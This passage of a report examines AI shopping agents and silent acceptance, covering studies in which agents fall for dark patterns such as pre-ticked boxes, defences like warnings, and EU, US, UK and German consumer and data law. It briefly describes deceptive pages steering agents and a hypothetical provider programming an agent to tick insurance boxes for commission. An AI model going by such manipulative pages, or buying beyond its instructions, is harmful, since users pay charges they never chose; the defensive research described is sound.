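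Ersoy and colleagues tried warnings at three levels of detail. The most specific warning, which named the dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, cut the agents' susceptibility by about 32%, but they still fell for the patterns 43% of the time. The test covered only two tasks, and a user who already knew that a site would add a warranty could remove it.

Asking the user looks more promising for pre-selected options. In the study by Tang and colleagues, only a third of people working alone unticked the box, but 80% avoided the problem when they supervised Operator. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, and the supervisors watched recordings of an agent that stops to ask about this kind of box, so Operator's behavior may account for some of the difference. Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulation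 elsewhere on the page. People who must approve many requests may also stop reading them, as users of coding agents often do.

Later research has looked at defenses other than warnings. *Don't Click That* (2026) studies training agents to resist deceptive pages, and *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) studies intervening before the agent acts. A firm could also use ordinary software as a partial defense. Before the agent submits an order, a program would list every ticked box and item in the cart, and hold the order if the firm's instructions don't cover all of them. The program wouldn't need to judge whether the seller meant to deceive anyone.

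### Missed deadlines

In all of these experiments, the agent was already working on a task when it faced the choice. None measured how often an agent failed to object within 48 hours of being sent a renewal notice. The experiments therefore leave out the crashes, full queues and lost messages that can keep a purchasing agent silent, and we can't use them to estimate how often agents in commercial use miss an opt-out deadline.

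A firm could measure this by sending test offers to its own agent, as long as the tests run for several months and cover software updates and busy periods. For each offer, the firm would need to record whether it arrived, whether the agent read it, what the agent decided and whether any objection went out before the deadline.

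## Which kinds of silent acceptance do consumer and privacy laws forbid?

Sellers in the United States and the European Union cannot make consumers pay for goods they never ordered, even if the consumers never respond. EU law also stops companies from treating an untouched checkbox as agreement to an extra payment or as consent to the use of personal data. Both legal systems let a subscription renew when the consumer says nothing, as long as the seller got proper consent at the start. Consumers have far more of these protections than businesses do, and generally keep them when an AI agent does the shopping, because most of the rules depend on what the seller did.

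Silence does not ordinarily count as acceptance. Consumer statutes remove some of the exceptions to that rule, and they often override agreements to treat silence as acceptance.

### Goods nobody ordered

Under the common law, people who use offered goods as their own have accepted them. In 1970 Congress reversed this rule for goods sent by mail. A person who receives merchandise by mail without having expressly requested or agreed to it may keep it, use it or throw it away without owing anything, and the sender may not mail them a bill.

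Article 27 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive covers unsolicited services, digital content, water, gas and electricity as well as goods. A consumer who receives any of these without asking for them does not have to pay, and failing to respond does not count as consent.

Suppose a company sends a household a coffee machine that nobody ordered, and emails the household's shopping agent that it will charge €200 unless the household returns it within 14 days. Under article 27, the household owes nothing, whether the agent crashed, ignored the email or decided that the machine was good value and said nothing.

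The protection does not apply if the agent ordered the machine. An agent might misread "find me a coffee machine" as an instruction to buy one, and the dispute would then be about whether it had the authority to do so. An EU consumer can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so if someone notices the mistake in time, it may cost only the return postage.

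### Boxes ticked in advance

Under article 22 of the same directive, a seller needs the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the seller instead relied on a default option that the consumer had to reject to avoid the charge, the consumer can reclaim the extra payment, but the rest of the contract remains binding.

If an agent books a €300 flight and doesn't untick a pre-ticked box for €25 of insurance, the traveller can therefore recover the €25. The airline cannot argue that the agent could easily have unticked the box, because the test under article 22 is how the airline obtained the consent. Agents are no better than people at removing pre-selected options, so shoppers who use agents need this protection as much as other shoppers do.

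The airline has a better case if the box was empty and the agent ticked it. Article 22 does not specify whether software can give a consumer's express consent, but if the agent is only a tool, the tick is the traveller's own. It would also be harsh to make the airline refund the charge when it did nothing to prompt the choice.

Article 22 would probably not help a traveller against the airline if the default were in the agent's settings instead of on the airline's page. For example, an agent's provider could earn commission from insurers and program the agent to tick every insurance box. The traveller would then need a claim against the provider, such as one for hiding the commission.

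### Consent to the use of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Its preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent. The company must be able to prove that the person consented.

The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules in 2019 to Planet49, which ran an online prize draw. The entry page had a pre-ticked box for consent to cookies that would track users' browsing for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent under the GDPR or the law it replaced. It reasoned that nobody could tell from an untouched box whether a user had agreed, had not read the text or had never noticed the box.

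A year later the court considered boxes that a telecoms company had ticked itself before customers signed their contracts. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice specifies conditions governing consent to processing of personal data* reports that such a contract, even when signed, could not show that a customer had validly agreed to the company keeping a copy of their identity document.

An agent that leaves a data consent box ticked has therefore not given consent for its user. An agent that clicks "accept all" to get past a cookie banner is a harder case. The click is an affirmative act, but the user may not know the site exists, so it is doubtful that the consent is informed or specific. The GDPR's preamble allows people to consent by choosing technical settings. A user who had told the agent to accept cookies for visitor statistics but refuse advertising cookies would have made a real choice.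 A general instruction to do whatever is needed to finish the task is little evidence of such a choice.

Companies do not always need consent. For example, they may use data that they need to perform a contract, or rely on a legitimate interest until the person successfully objects. In California, a company may generally sell an adult's data until that person opts out. California requires companies to honour automatic opt-out signals from browsers, so an agent that sends the signal on every visit protects its user without having to read anything. If the agent's browser doesn't send the signal and the user stays silent, the company may keep selling the data.

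### Subscriptions that renew until someone cancels

American regulators use the name "negative option" for a contract term that treats a customer's silence as acceptance. AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026) lists automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid plans among the common types. Legislatures regulate how these arrangements start and how customers can end them, rather than banning them, probably because many people want their electricity or newspaper to continue without signing up again each month.

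The main federal statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, known as ROSCA. Before an online seller charges a consumer under a negative option, it must do three things:

1. disclose all the material terms clearly before it takes the consumer's billing details;
2. get the consumer's express informed consent to the charge;
3. provide a simple way to stop further charges.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon under ROSCA of enrolling millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, a judge found that Amazon had broken the statute by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Days later, Amazon settled for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. Customers who had signed up through the disputed pages and used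 no more than three Prime benefits in any year got refunds automatically. Their inactivity had kept the payments going, but the settlement treated it as evidence that they had never wanted the subscription.

In 2024 the FTC also issued a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have set disclosure, consent and cancellation requirements for negative options in all media, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's economic effects. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the ruling revived the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans such as book clubs that announce each shipment and send it unless the member declines.

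In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking on negative options. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the FTC's notice contained no draft text and that the agency asked whether a new rule was necessary. The FTC closed comments in April, and it has to propose the text of a rule before it can adopt one. Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) points out that ROSCA stays fully in force regardless of the outcome.

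State and European rules differ most in what the seller must do after the customer has signed up.

| Law | At the start | Before renewal | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal (ROSCA) | Clear terms and express informed consent | No reminder required | A simple way to stop charges |
| California | Express consent to the renewal terms | A yearly reminder, and 7 to 30 days' notice of a price change | Online cancellation for online sign-ups |
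| EU | An order button that makes clear the customer must pay | No general duty to send reminders | 14 days to withdraw and, since June 2026, an online withdrawal function |
| UK (2024 Act) | Key terms shown prominently | Reminders, including before a free trial ends | Easy cancellation, and a second 14-day period after a trial or a renewal for a year or more |

The British rules in the table are part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Ministers planned to bring them into force in spring 2026 but postponed them to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

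### When the agent misses the cancellation date

Suppose a user tells an agent to start a free month of a video service and cancel before the first €15 charge. The agent signs up, then crashes on day 29 before cancelling. If the service disclosed the charge, got consent and offered easy cancellation, it has complied with ROSCA and can keep the money. It had no way to know that the agent was supposed to cancel.

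The user has a stronger claim if they only asked the agent to find a film for the evening. The agent may have read that the trial would become a paid plan, but ROSCA requires the consumer's own informed consent. A court could treat the user as knowing what the agent knew, but that would weaken a statute meant to ensure people know about a charge before they pay it.

EU law also gives consumers limited help. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer who takes a free trial normally has only one right to withdraw, at the start of the trial. The customer gets a second right when the paid period begins only if the seller did not make clear that the trial would lead to charges. The British rules would always give a second withdrawal period, which would help a user whose agent failed to cancel, but only if the user sees the charge within 14 days.

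Germany limits the damage in a different way. Since March 2022, standard terms for most consumer subscriptions can provide for silent renewal only if the customer can then leave at any time on no more than a month's notice. If the video service had renewed for a year, the missed date would have cost €180. Under this rule, a user who cancels after noticing the first charge pays for about one more month. The rule suits unreliable agents because it reduces the cost of every missed deadline, whatever caused it.

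Some companies block AI agents from their sites, so a cancellation button might work for a person but not for the agent that signed up. ROSCA requires a "simple" cancellation mechanism without specifying who must be able to use it. A company that lets agents subscribe but blocks them from cancelling would have trouble arguing that its mechanism is simple.

### A bank's clause that made silence consent

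EU payment law expressly allows banks to have customers agree in advance that their silence will count as acceptance of later changes. An Austrian consumer association challenged one such clause in the CJEU case *DenizBank AG contre Verein für Konsumenteninformation* (2020). An adviser to the court had proposed that banks should need explicit consent for essential changes, but the judges disagreed. According to Hogan Lovells' *CJEU rules on scope of variation provisions under PSD2*, they found no limit in the payment rules on the kinds of terms that banks could change this way. They added that a clause in a consumer contract must also pass the EU's separate test for unfair terms.

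Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied that second test five months later in *XI ZR 26/20* (2021). Postbank's terms allowed it to propose changes two months ahead and treat customers as agreeing unless they refused before the changes took effect. The bank had to state in each proposal that silence would count as agreement, and customers could close the affected payment account free of charge. A similar clause covered fees for services such as running an account. Two lower courts had found nothing wrong with the clauses.

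The BGH held both clauses invalid in consumer contracts. Postbank argued that nobody could sensibly list in advance every change it might need. The judges took this as confirmation that the clause had no limits. A bank could use it to rewrite the whole contract, even though German law normally requires the customer to accept a new contract. The order covered contracts made since April 1977.

Later rulings stopped banks from getting round the decision in two ways. A cooperative bank told customers who had not answered its request for consent that any further transfer or cash withdrawal would count as agreement. A Hanover court stopped this in 2022, according to PKF Fasselt's *Current accounts*. That result contrasts with the American ruling that two women accepted Tile's new terms by opening its app. In November 2024, the BGH also allowed a customer to reclaim account fees that he had paid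 for years without objecting.

### Can a bank get 100,000 signatures?

German banks had used clauses of this kind since 1937, and they complained that they could not run mass contracts without them. Their joint association, Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, reported in *AGB-Anpassungen in Bankverträgen massengeschäftstauglich und kundengerecht gestalten* (2022) that banks had to seek express consent for more than 100 million existing contracts. In its example, a bank with 100,000 customers used to record about 500 objections to a change but now had to record 100,000 consents. Customers also had less to do under the old system, because only those who disliked a change needed to act.

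The argument about cost is strong, but the bank cannot infer from 500 objections that the other 99,500 customers agreed. If 20,000 customers disliked a new fee and only one in 40 of them objected, the bank would still receive 500 objections. About a fifth of the silent customers would then be paying a fee they did not want.

The ruling can also harm customers who stay silent. A bank that gets no answer can end the contract, and Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen, a regional consumer advice centre, warned that people who overlooked such a letter could be without an account for a time. For many people, that would be worse than paying a slightly higher fee. An agent that failed to pass on the bank's letter could cause the same harm, even though its silence would not legally count as consent.

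The banks proposed a compromise in which silence would count as acceptance if the change did not substantially alter the contract, but a bank would need express consent to introduce a fee for the first time. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had not ruled out narrower clauses, and since September 2021 the banks' standard terms have mostly limited deemed consent to changes that favour the customer or that a new law or ruling requires. This limit is sensible because few customers would refuse such changes, and wrongly assuming consent to them does little harm.

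AI agents weaken the banks' argument because an agent can read and answer a proposal at almost no cost. But if customers tell their agents to accept whatever the bank sends, the bank will collect 100,000 express consents and learn no more about what its customers want than it did from their silence.

### What is left for business buyers

The purchasing firm in the running example has almost none of these protections. The Consumer Rights Directive covers only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. The GDPR also protects individuals. It would help the firm's manager if the agent left a box ticked that let the supplier track the manager's browsing, but it would not affect the price of parts. The German ruling concerned consumers, and according to PayTechLaw's *Fee and contract amendment clauses in banks’ GTCs invalid*, it is unclear whether such clauses are also invalid between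 businesses.

American law is broader in places and can protect businesses too. The statute on unordered merchandise protects any "recipient", and the FTC has used it against sellers that shipped unordered supplies to small businesses. If the supplier sent 200 extra parts that nobody had requested, the firm could try to treat them as a gift even after using them, although a court might see an over-delivery between regular trading partners as a mistake to put right. The FTC has also used ROSCA on behalf of businesses, accusing the payment processor First American in 2022 of trapping small firms in renewing contracts. The company settled for $4.9 million, so no court decided whether those firms counted as consumers.

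Some states regulate contract renewals between businesses. In New York, a company that services or repairs property can enforce an automatic renewal clause only if it reminds the customer of the clause, in person or by certified mail, 15 to 30 days before the cancellation deadline. A message to a purchasing agent would not be enough. The law does not cover contracts to supply parts, so a firm buying parts would have to rely on the ordinary rule that silence is not acceptance.

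### What regulators expect of shopping agents

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published in March 2026 by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the most detailed advice. It says businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. They must train their agents to respect cancellation rights and to obtain any consent the law requires, and they risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance mainly covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers. If a seller's agent recorded a consumer's silence as consent to an extra charge, the seller would be as liable as if a salesperson had done it.

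The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) discusses agents that act for consumers, such as a service that switches providers and cancels subscriptions for its users. It suggests safeguards that include mandatory confirmation before high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent goes outside its instructions.

Requiring an agent to ask for confirmation works well when the danger is that the agent will do something, but badly for subscriptions that renew unless someone cancels them. An agent that asks "Shall I cancel?" and waits for an answer will let the subscription renew if the user is asleep. Users would be safer if they authorised cancellations in advance, or told the agent to cancel any trial they had not chosen to keep.

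On 30 October 2026 the CMA and its counterparts for financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), and in November they wrote to ministers. According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), they expect banks and telecoms companies to keep meeting their duties to customers who act through an agent. On this view, a bank could not skip a warning it owes a customer just because the customer's agent was handling the account. In the United States, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026).

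When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not publish the changes, but it said it expects such terms to match the provider's marketing and not to surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A provider that advertises an agent as able to manage subscriptions would therefore take a risk by stating, deep in its terms, that the user bears the cost of every cancellation the agent misses.
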